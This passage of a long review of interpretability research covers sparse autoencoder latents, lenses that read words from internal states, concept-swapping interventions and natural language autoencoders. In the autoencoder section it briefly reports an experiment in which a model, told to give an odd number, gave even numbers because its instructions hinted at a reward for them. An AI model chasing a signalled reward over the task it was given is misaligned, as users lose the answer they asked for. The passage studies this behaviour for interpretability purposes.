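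GPT-2 computes the state at "how" without using the later words "I train you", so the difference must come from the text before "how". A prefix that ends in "just how" usually leads to a statement of degree, while other prefixes allow several kinds of continuation. If that explains the mixture, these latents partly summarise the completion cloud.

A similar group of latents in Gemma responds to possessives. Different latents activate most strongly when the possessors are objects ("the valve's stem"), named people or groups, or people in a general role ("the plaintiffs' burden"). When a use falls between two of these types, one latent weakens roughly in proportion as the other strengthens.

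How strongly latents are active can matter even when the signature stays the same, and Jaccard similarity can't detect differences in strength. Another group of latents in Gemma responds to "of" in phrases about quantity, with one latent for "some of" and another for "all of". Both are active in "many of" and "almost all of", but the first is stronger in "many of" and the second in "almost all of".

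The meaning of a latent can also depend on which others are active. In GPT-2's first layer, one latent looks like a duplicate of the latent for "Tuesday", judging by the passages that activate it most. But it is also active alongside the latents for the other days of the week, where it indicates that the token has no space before it.

Clarke and colleagues found their examples by looking through the groups for interpretable ones, without independent ratings of how ambiguous each use was. The groups also became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. A wider SAE might have a separate latent for some of the intermediate uses.

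### Human categories and typical members

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how typical various items were of a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used three of these studies, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, to test more than 40 language models. They sorted the models' vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were categories, then compared the clusters with the human categories. Their measure, adjusted mutual information (AMI), is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

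The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed decoder-only models 100 times its size. But the models did poorly on typicality, which Shani and colleagues measured by the similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

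Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. This conclusion is less convincing, because their measure of efficiency gives better scores to clusters with little spread in the model's own vector space. The algorithm that produced the models' clusters works by minimising this spread, whereas the human categories were formed without regard to it.

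Bolik and colleagues repeated the experiment with SAE signatures. If latents correspond to interpretable concepts, overlap between signatures might match human judgements better than similarity between dense vectors. They put each word in the sentence "This is a {word}.", recorded the latents active at the word, and clustered the words by the Jaccard similarity between these sets of latents. Their main results are for Gemma 3 270M, where the signatures did slightly worse than the dense states. The table gives the AMI at the best layer of each model. The Gemma SAEs all have about 16,000 latents, with an average L0 of roughly 60 to 150.

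| Model | Dense states | SAE signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.456 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.439 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

The signatures did slightly better in the three largest Gemma models, so they aren't always worse. Sparser SAEs for these models mostly scored lower. The absolute values also depend on the method. Bolik and colleagues got an AMI of 0.06 to 0.12 for static embeddings, far below the average of 0.45 in the original study. They tested fewer models and used a different clustering algorithm, but it is unclear whether these differences explain such a large gap.

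Signature overlap had close to zero correlation with human typicality ratings in most categories. It matched the similarity between dense states from the same layer much better. An SAE computes its latents from those states, so this suggests that it mostly preserves the similarities already present in them. Comparing "robin" with "bird" may also be a poor test of typicality, because the signature at "bird" can include latents for the word itself, which no kind of bird would share. Comparing each bird with the average of all the birds would avoid this problem.

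Bolik and colleagues also looked for groups among 30,000 short passages of ordinary text from The Pile, a large text collection. To compare two passages, they matched each token with the token in the other passage that shared the most active latents, then averaged the number shared. This produced recognisable groups, including passages about political conferences, maths problems and statements about Donald Trump.

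One group consisted of pages that each list the meanings of an ambiguous name. All contain the phrase "may refer to", but the overlap was greatest at the names themselves, such as "Airjack" and "Tubercled frog". These names have little in common, but each page begins with its title followed immediately by the same name, so the model may detect the format and already predict "may refer to". The shared latents would then reflect the page type or the upcoming text rather than the name's meaning. Bolik and colleagues didn't score the groups or compare them with groups based on dense states, so the exercise shows only that signature overlap can find related passages.

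### What happens to "shovel" in "yellow shovel"

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if a signature is a list of properties, the signature at "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should keep all the latents of "shovel" alone and gain some for "yellow", which would make it close to the union of the two words' signatures.

Bolik and colleagues first checked that SAEs can behave this way. They created artificial 50-dimensional states from 10, 50 or 100 known features, whose directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Each feature was present 20% of the time. They trained SAEs on these states, then compared the signature for two features present at once with the union of the signatures for each feature alone. The Jaccard similarity was mostly between 0.8 and 1. The result also held with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, as long as the SAE was large enough.

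In another version, with feature directions from a real Gemma SAE, the union rule worked less well for SAEs with around 200 latents. Some even smaller SAEs scored well, but an SAE can do so without distinguishing any features if it activates the same latents for every state. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike *shovel* and *tool*. The check therefore shows that SAEs can satisfy the union rule, but gives little reason to expect this in real text.

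For the real test, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences that start with a noun and add up to five adjectives, such as colours, sizes and conditions. They always compared the signatures at the noun. If $S_\ell(t_0)$ is the signature in layer $\ell$ without adjectives and $S_\ell(t_k)$ is the signature with $k$ adjectives, the lost-latent rate is

$$R_\ell^{(k)} = \frac{|S_\ell(t_0) \setminus S_\ell(t_k)|}{|S_\ell(t_0)|}$$

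The numerator of the lost-latent rate counts the latents that were active before the change but not after it. Suppose "shovel" has 20 active latents on its own and 24 in "yellow shovel", with 15 in common. Five of the original 20 are no longer active, so the lost-latent rate is 25%. Nine are new, so the Jaccard similarity is 15/29, or 0.52. If all 20 had stayed active and four new ones had been added, the lost-latent rate would be zero and the Jaccard similarity 0.83.

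| Comparison | Latents lost |
|---|---|
| Most layers and numbers of adjectives | 20% to 60% |
| One adjective, early layers | lower than in later layers |
| One adjective, later layers | levels off at about 50% |
| Five adjectives instead of one | about 20 percentage points more |

The rate rose more slowly after the second adjective. When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one before it, the largest loss usually came with the first adjective.

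Grammar could explain some of this pattern. In "This is a shovel", the noun directly follows "a", and the first adjective added separates them. A latent for nouns that directly follow an article should then switch off, and more adjectives would not affect it. Other latents at the noun may represent expectations about the next words, which an adjective could also change. A useful control would be a sentence such as "This is also a shovel", which changes the text without describing the shovel differently. Without such a control, it is hard to tell how much of the loss is related to meaning.

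### Whether the latents have really gone

The lost-latent rate gives every lost latent the same weight, whether its activation fell from 6 to 0 or from just above the SAE's threshold to just below it. If the five lost latents in the example each had an activation of 0.2 and the other 15 each had an activation of 4, the word would lose 25% of its latents but less than 2% of its total activation.

Bolik and colleagues looked at each latent's pre-activation $\alpha$, the encoder's output before the nonlinear function. They classed a lost latent as near zero if $\alpha$ was between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, and as negative if $\alpha$ was below $-\theta$. For JumpReLU SAEs, $\theta$ was the latent's own threshold. A clearly negative value would suggest that the adjective had pushed the state away from the latent's direction.

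They also applied each layer's SAE to the states in earlier layers, to see whether a lost latent had been active there. In Gemma 3 270M, few of the latents lost in the early layers had been active before. The share rose to about 60% for those lost in the middle layers, then fell again in later layers. About 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero at the noun in the layer where they were lost, and few were negative. The model may therefore have used many of these latents earlier in its computation. This evidence is indirect because an SAE trained on one layer may not work reliably on another.

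The high share of near-zero values is consistent with thresholds causing many of the losses but doesn't confirm it, because a latent that dropped from ten times its threshold to exactly zero would also count as near zero. The analysis would need to include each latent's strength before the adjective and weight the losses by it.

Thresholds also can't be the whole explanation, because the SAE for Mistral 7B lost latents at a similar rate with a plain ReLU, which has no threshold above zero. Nearly all its lost latents were negative. That may partly reflect the choice of $\theta = 0.1$ for SAEs without learned thresholds. Bolik and colleagues based this value on the angles between vectors, but pre-activations also depend on the length of the state. GPT-2 showed no clear pattern, and its top-k SAEs can't add a latent without dropping another.

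Two other explanations, interference and absorption, seem incomplete. In interference, the directions for "yellow" happen to weaken some of those for "shovel". Adding many random latent directions to the states caused losses of a similar size in some layers. But in the Gemma models this happened mainly in early and middle layers, while the losses from real adjectives increased with depth. In absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one. The Gemma SAEs are designed to reduce absorption, yet their losses were similar to those of other SAEs. However, this comparison is across different language models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

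The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a signature is a list of properties that only grows as a description becomes more specific. It is weaker evidence against feature composition in general, because in that theory features have strengths and context can remove them, as when *ferocious* disappears from "lion" in "toy lion". But "yellow" doesn't contradict anything about a shovel, so defenders of the theory still have to explain why the losses are so large. The most natural reply is that many of the lost latents were never part of the meaning of "shovel".

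### Interpretable latents in models that have learned nothing

That reply requires a way to tell which latents represent meaning. Researchers often rely on automated interpretability scores for this. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation of the latent. A model then uses the explanation to predict which tokens in other passages activate the latent, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are.

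Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high automated interpretability score shows that a model has learned the feature. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which left the models unable to predict text. They then trained top-k SAEs on the original and randomized models and scored 100 latents from each SAE.

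In the largest model, the latents from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a further control, the team gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so "Paris" had a different embedding each time. The scores then fell almost to chance.

This control suggests why the random models did so well. Even with random weights, a transformer normally gives "Paris" the same embedding every time, and some of that information remains in later layers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "Paris", and "the word Paris" is an accurate explanation of it. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models tended to respond to one token or a few, in both early and late layers. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

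An interpretability score therefore shows that someone can describe when a latent fires, but not that the latent represents anything the model has learned. The category experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because "robin" and "sparrow" are different words, and there is no reason to expect a model whose embeddings are also random to give them similar states. Tests of word senses are stronger still, because the word is the same in both sentences. Running the sense and adjective experiments on random models would show how much of each result depends on training.

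### Latents that miss examples of their own meaning

A label can also accurately describe the passages that activate a latent even if many other passages that fit the label don't activate it. For example, a latent might activate only in passages about watermelons but stay inactive in many of them. Its absence from a signature would then be weak evidence that the text isn't about watermelons.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the share of relevant texts that activate it. To estimate it, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate the latent, asked for 10 similar ones, and measured the share of the new passages that activated it. They didn't describe the latent in words, so a bad label couldn't affect the result.

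They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents they tested with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Most interpretable latents were much more sensitive, but a high interpretability score didn't guarantee high sensitivity. To check whether the new passages were poor matches for the originals, human raters compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with passages that had activated it. The raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

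Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in seven other types of SAE. Among SAEs of the same size, it was higher when more latents were active at once. These averages are probably too high, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that stopped firing when the team shortened the passages. Together, these made up 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

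Low sensitivity could account for some of the latents that "shovel" loses. If each latent has a sensitivity of 0.86, about 14% of the latents active in one text would be missing from another with the same relevant content. This is only a rough guide, since the adjective experiments used different SAEs, but it suggests that low sensitivity could explain most of a 20% loss, while a 50% loss would need some other explanation.

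## Reading continuations from internal states and testing them by intervention

Comparing signatures can show which latents are active when a word has a certain meaning, but not whether the model uses them. Suppose a latent for financial institutions is active at "bank" whenever the model predicts "to deposit". The latent might make that continuation more likely. Or it might have no effect, if an earlier word such as "salary" activates the latent and also makes the continuation likely by another route. The recorded activations would look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to change the state at "bank" while the model runs, without changing the text, and see whether the continuation changes.

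Testing by intervention requires a direction to change and some idea of what it represents. Researchers can find directions with an SAE and label them afterwards, or use a lens to look for the direction that leads to each word in the vocabulary.

### The logit lens

The oldest of these methods is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally applies its final normalisation and its unembedding matrix only to the last layer's state. But the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so the same two steps also work on the state $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

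$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually read the top few.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. In a model whose states have two dimensions, the unembedding might read the score for "river" from the second dimension. A middle layer might store its information about rivers in the first dimension, and a later layer might copy half of that value into the second. If the middle state is (3, 0), the logit lens gives "river" a score of 0, although the later layer will raise it to 1.5. Errors like this matter less near the end of the network, where few layers remain.

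The tuned lens fits a linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. But if states about spiders often lead to the answer "8", the map can learn to output "8" directly from those states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the steps before it.

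### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues use derivatives instead of a fitted map. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a very small change to the state at layer $\ell$ would change the final state. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this matrix over a thousand prompts, over every position $t$ in each prompt, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'} \frac{\partial\, h_L(t')}{\partial\, h_\ell(t)}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{logit lens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

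Here $L$ is the last layer. Because later positions count, a change at "bank" can register even if it only affects the text several words later. Averaging over prompts picks out what a direction generally makes the model likely to say, rather than what it does in one particular sentence. In the two-dimensional example,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

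and "river" gets its score of 1.5. If $J$ were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens.

Each token also has a J-lens vector at each layer, given by its row of $W_U J_\ell$. For "river", the unembedding row (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the state. The J-lens vectors therefore form a dictionary of directions, each already labelled with a token.

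The vocabulary has more tokens than the state has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any state. To make the description informative, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space is their name for the set of states these combinations can produce. Any real state is then the sum of its closest match in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so most of the variance is in the remainder.

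Most of the experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. Before about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain recognisable words that often stay near the top over several neighbouring positions. After that, they switch to the next token.

Layer 38 is also roughly where the model settles on one reading of ambiguous input. The team blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the state moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From layer 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other. This suggests that a state with aspects of both readings, as Jurafsky and Martin describe for an ambiguous "it", may not last beyond the early layers, although a blended embedding differs from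 an ordinary ambiguous word.

### Words that are neither in the text nor about to follow

The table gives some of the words that the J-lens ranked highly in the middle layers.

| Task | Words in the readout | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has | "spider" | "8" |
| Copy a sentence about a painting while thinking of citrus fruits, read partway through "crookedly" | "orange", "lemon" | the rest of "crookedly" |
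| Calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | "21", then "42" in later layers | "49" |
| Count to five and introspect | "halfway", "done" | the numbers |

None of these words appears in the prompt or is the next token. More generally, the top J-lens words rarely matched the model's actual prediction in early layers, matched it somewhat more often in the middle layers, and matched it much more often only in the last few.

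The citrus example is a problem for the completion cloud as an account of meaning. While the model copies the sentence about the painting, nearly every plausible continuation is the rest of that sentence, so "orange" has almost no weight in the cloud. Telling the model to think about dogs instead would barely change the cloud but would presumably change the middle-layer state.

The trajectory theory can still be defended, because its function $M_s$ scores every continuation, however unlikely. If the text continued with someone asking which fruit the model had in mind, "orange" would probably score higher after the citrus instruction than after the one about dogs. Such a question is unlikely, so the completion cloud leaves out this difference, and a sample of 20 trajectories would almost certainly miss it too.

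The J-lens fits this broader version of the theory quite well, since it is defined by what a state makes the model more likely to say across many contexts. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that they might have planted a thought in it, then added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model didn't start talking about lightning, but it named lightning when it came to report the thought. The vector seems to represent something the model can say when it is relevant.

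In other cases, the readout and the cloud may largely agree. After the model had read "shark" in a list of animals, the readout included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After eight animals, the readout was mostly animal words, including many that had not appeared yet. These words are related in meaning to the listed animals, but many are also likely to come next. "Spider" could also easily appear later if the model explains its answer. Sampling long continuations and counting how often they contain the readout words would show how much of each readout the cloud covers.

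### Swapping words inside the model

To test whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another during the computation. If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the new state is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h$$

Here $c$ contains the amounts of the two vectors in the state $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the correct amounts even if the vectors are not at right angles. A state with 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant", and the part of $h$ at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

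After this swap, the model's answer about the animal that spins webs changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A swap can also change the words leading up to a planned one. The model completed a couplet about a soldier with "the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of that line. When the team swapped "fight" for "light" at every position, the model wrote "the morning light".

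The same swap can work for different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first 40% of the time, or 53% when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the state.

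Any direction correlated with "spider" might have the same effect, so these results don't yet show that J-lens vectors are special. The team therefore built a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts about that concept and subtracting an average for other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, then repeated the swaps. In the first test, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second test, the model answered a two-step question, and the swap succeeded only if the new answer was the most likely one.

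| What the swap changes | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance in the first test and 10% to 15% in the second. A small part of a state can therefore have most of the effect on the model's output.

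The first test provides limited evidence because the J-lens picks out directions that make the model say a word, and the test checks whether the model says it. The second is better evidence because swapping the middle step, "spider", has to change a different word, the answer "8". The "spider" vector could still contain some of the answer, but then swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should work at the same depth. But swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

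### Words the model can read but doesn't need

A word can also be readable from the internal states without affecting the continuation. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages in different languages and, in its internal states, swapped the name of each passage's language for another. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally common in the readouts for all these tasks, so readouts alone would not have revealed the difference.

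However, this swap applied only to the question and left the states in the passage unchanged, so the model may have continued in Spanish by copying from those states. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. The team replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties at every position, and the line breaks stayed in the same places. But the readouts for this task contained no number words before the swap, so the swap may have had little to change.

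A broader test removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was nearly unaffected. In ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less than the answers to two-step questions did. The predictions that did change often depended on an inference, such as inferring the nationality of the botanist a species was named after.

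This suggests that much of a completion cloud comes from processing outside the J-space. But the team did not remove any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to study reasoning rather than output. The experiment therefore understates how much these vectors contribute to ordinary continuations.

### Disagreement over which lens works

A replication on the smallest GPT-2 compared how highly the logit lens and the J-lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction over 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two almost tied at the other, with typical ranks of 220 for the logit lens and 221 for the J-lens.

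Fitting the lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still did worse at every layer. It was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead.

Next-token recovery is a poor test of a method for finding unspoken steps. A lens that outputs "spider" just before the model writes "8" fails this test even though it works as intended. Ranking measures also give higher scores to lenses that favour common tokens such as commas. The result for tokens further ahead is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens explicitly includes effects on later positions, but most of those tokens are also ordinary words that depend on grammar.

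Model size may matter too. GPT-2 small can answer few two-step questions, so it may have few intermediate steps to find, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. But size can't be the whole explanation. *The Jacobian lens* reports that in a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, the J-lens found intermediate concepts better than the logit lens did, mainly in the middle layers. Both lenses found very little in the hardest tests, which used poetry and word associations.

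An outside researcher reviewed the work at Anthropic's request and reproduced several of its findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer accepts that models store intermediate results in directions that many later steps can use, but treats J-lens vectors as a rough approximation to those directions, since there is no reason for every concept to match one token. The reviewer also notes that in the original comparisons, a version of the lens limited to the current position was only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the advantage came from including later tokens. This fits the trajectory experiments, where much of the information about meaning also seemed to lie beyond the next token.

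*R-Lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) argues that the J-lens is noisy in early layers because errors build up as the derivatives pass back through the network. The R-lens holds some quantities constant in that calculation, such as the factor that normalises each state. It had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was greatest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

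At "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. Early layers therefore contain readable concepts, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues had left open. These associations matter for token meaning because they appear at the word itself, long before an answer requires them.

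### Concepts longer than one token

A lens with one vector per token cannot distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee" if both appear as "black". Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would have the same average. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes a two-step method called Concept Lens. First, the model completes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens into phrases, using the original prompt as a guide. Then the model processes each phrase in a fixed, unrelated passage, and the method compares the resulting states with the one under study.

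The researchers tested this on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt required an unstated concept of several tokens, such as "black hole" in a question whose answer is "event horizon". The table shows how often the concept reached the top ten at any of the middle layers, averaged over the models. For the last column, they added the correct concept to the candidate list.

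| Method | Full method | Correct concept supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens, which uses a fixed list of concepts | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The main difficulty is proposing the right phrase rather than recognising it. Template Lens did badly largely because its list contained only 25.7% of the concepts.

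The model sees the original prompt when it proposes phrases, so it could guess "black hole" from the text even if the state contained no such concept. The scoring step reduces this risk by comparing each phrase with the state. In one example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when the context made a remark sarcastic and 4,930th when the same remark was sincere.

Gong and colleagues also swapped the concepts' vectors. They counted a swap as clean if the new concept's answer entered the model's ten most likely tokens and the original answer left them. Swaps were clean in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with about 1% to 10% for Template Lens and at most 1.6% for random directions. Failed swaps are hard to interpret because a model might answer a question without representing the concept the researchers expected.

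### Describing a state in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a state in a few paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a state $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation of it. The other, the reconstructor, produces a reconstruction $\hat h$ from the explanation alone. As with an SAE, the aim is for $\hat h$ to be close to $h$, but an NLA encodes the state as text instead of a list of latents.

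The team measures accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average state $\bar h$ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Both copies first train on summaries of text written by Claude, which raises the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to better reconstructions, which brings the final scores to 0.6 to 0.8.

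A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, because the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The team also tested whether the explanations revealed facts that the state should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results on five such tests improved during training, though sometimes only a little, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

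The explanations still contain many false statements about the text, and training didn't reduce them. Statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. An explanation might correctly identify the subject as Korean historical records but name a source that the text never mentions. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that the same errors could affect statements about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check.

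Researchers can test an explanation by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended a couplet about grabbing a carrot with "rabbit", and the explanation of its internal state at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese in the explanation, reconstructed a state from each of the original and edited versions, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. With a strong enough change, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

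The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment avoids this problem because the edited words were not part of the answer. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

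The explanation of the carrot line described the prefix's style and subject and sketched its completion cloud by suggesting possible endings. But the initial training on summaries influences what the verbalizer writes about, so this mixture doesn't show how the model organises the information. The fraction of variance explained is a poor guide to what matters for the output. The J-space part of a concept vector accounted for most of the effect on the model's answers but less than a tenth of the variance, so an explanation could capture 0.8 of the variance and still leave out something important.

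### What latents respond to and what they promote

Researchers usually label an SAE latent by reading the text that activates it. They can also describe its effect on the model's output by applying the logit lens to the latent's direction $d_i$. The product $W_U d_i$ ranks tokens by how strongly the latent pushes the model towards them. This ranking misses effects that pass through later layers, so another approach is to strengthen the latent while the model runs and record which tokens become more likely.

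*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that describes the input and output sides of a latent and tests the descriptions. An output description's score is the share of the total increase in logits that it covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that became less likely. Suppose strengthening a latent raises the logit of "cute" by 3 and "lovely" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1. "Affectionate words" covers the full increase and scores 1. "Words for animals' temperaments" might also cover "fierce", which would reduce its score to 0.75.

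They applied this to 250 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B and compared the two descriptions for the 215 latents where both passed their tests.

| Relation between the two sides | Share | Text that activates the latent | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
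| No clear connection | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The boundary between the first two groups is a matter of judgement, and a language model helped to draw it. Someone else might treat tourism and tourist destinations as the same topic. The tests also measured only the next token. Even so, a label based on activating text is often an incomplete description of what a latent does. One latent was active on text about eligibility for programmes and promoted "apply" and "file", which are natural continuations rather than synonyms of eligibility. Similarly, a latent labelled "financial institution" at "bank" could promote "deposit", the names of banks, or something less obvious.

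This distinction matters for steering, in which researchers strengthen a latent to make the model write about a chosen concept. Liu, Li and colleagues used their descriptions to choose latents for 500 steering tasks. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, steering scores were 23.2% higher than without selection and 30.5% higher than with an earlier method based on output scores. The baseline score was only 0.140, so the absolute improvement was small.

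Successful steering shows that a direction *can* change the continuation, but not that the model normally uses it that way. Strong steering may also create a state that never occurs in ordinary text. Swaps are somewhat better evidence because they exchange amounts already present in the state. Removing a direction tests more directly whether the model relies on it. But removal can miss a direction's role if the model has the same information elsewhere.

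The J-lens may also help explain why "shovel" loses so many latents in "yellow shovel". Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE latents have directions close to the J-space, and that the others are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. If most of the lost latents are not close to the J-space, the loss is less of a problem for the view that features make up a word's meaning. It is a bigger problem if many of them are close to it and removing them changes what the model can say about the shovel.

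## Whether neurons are a better unit than learned features

The latents in a signature come from a second network, so they depend on that network's size, sparsity and training. A language model also has its own units, the neurons in its MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Grindrod gives the same reason for turning to SAEs, but several studies from 2026 dispute it.

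Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron $j$ has three vectors of weights, $g_j$, $u_j$ and $w_j$:

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w_j$$

Here $x$ is the state entering the layer. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. A positive activation $a_j$ adds the vector $w_j$ to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles. The sum has the same form as the output of an SAE's decoder, but the vectors belong to the model itself.

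### The evidence from image models

The most famous neuron with unrelated functions was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was that the network had too few neurons and so stored its features in superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original evidence.

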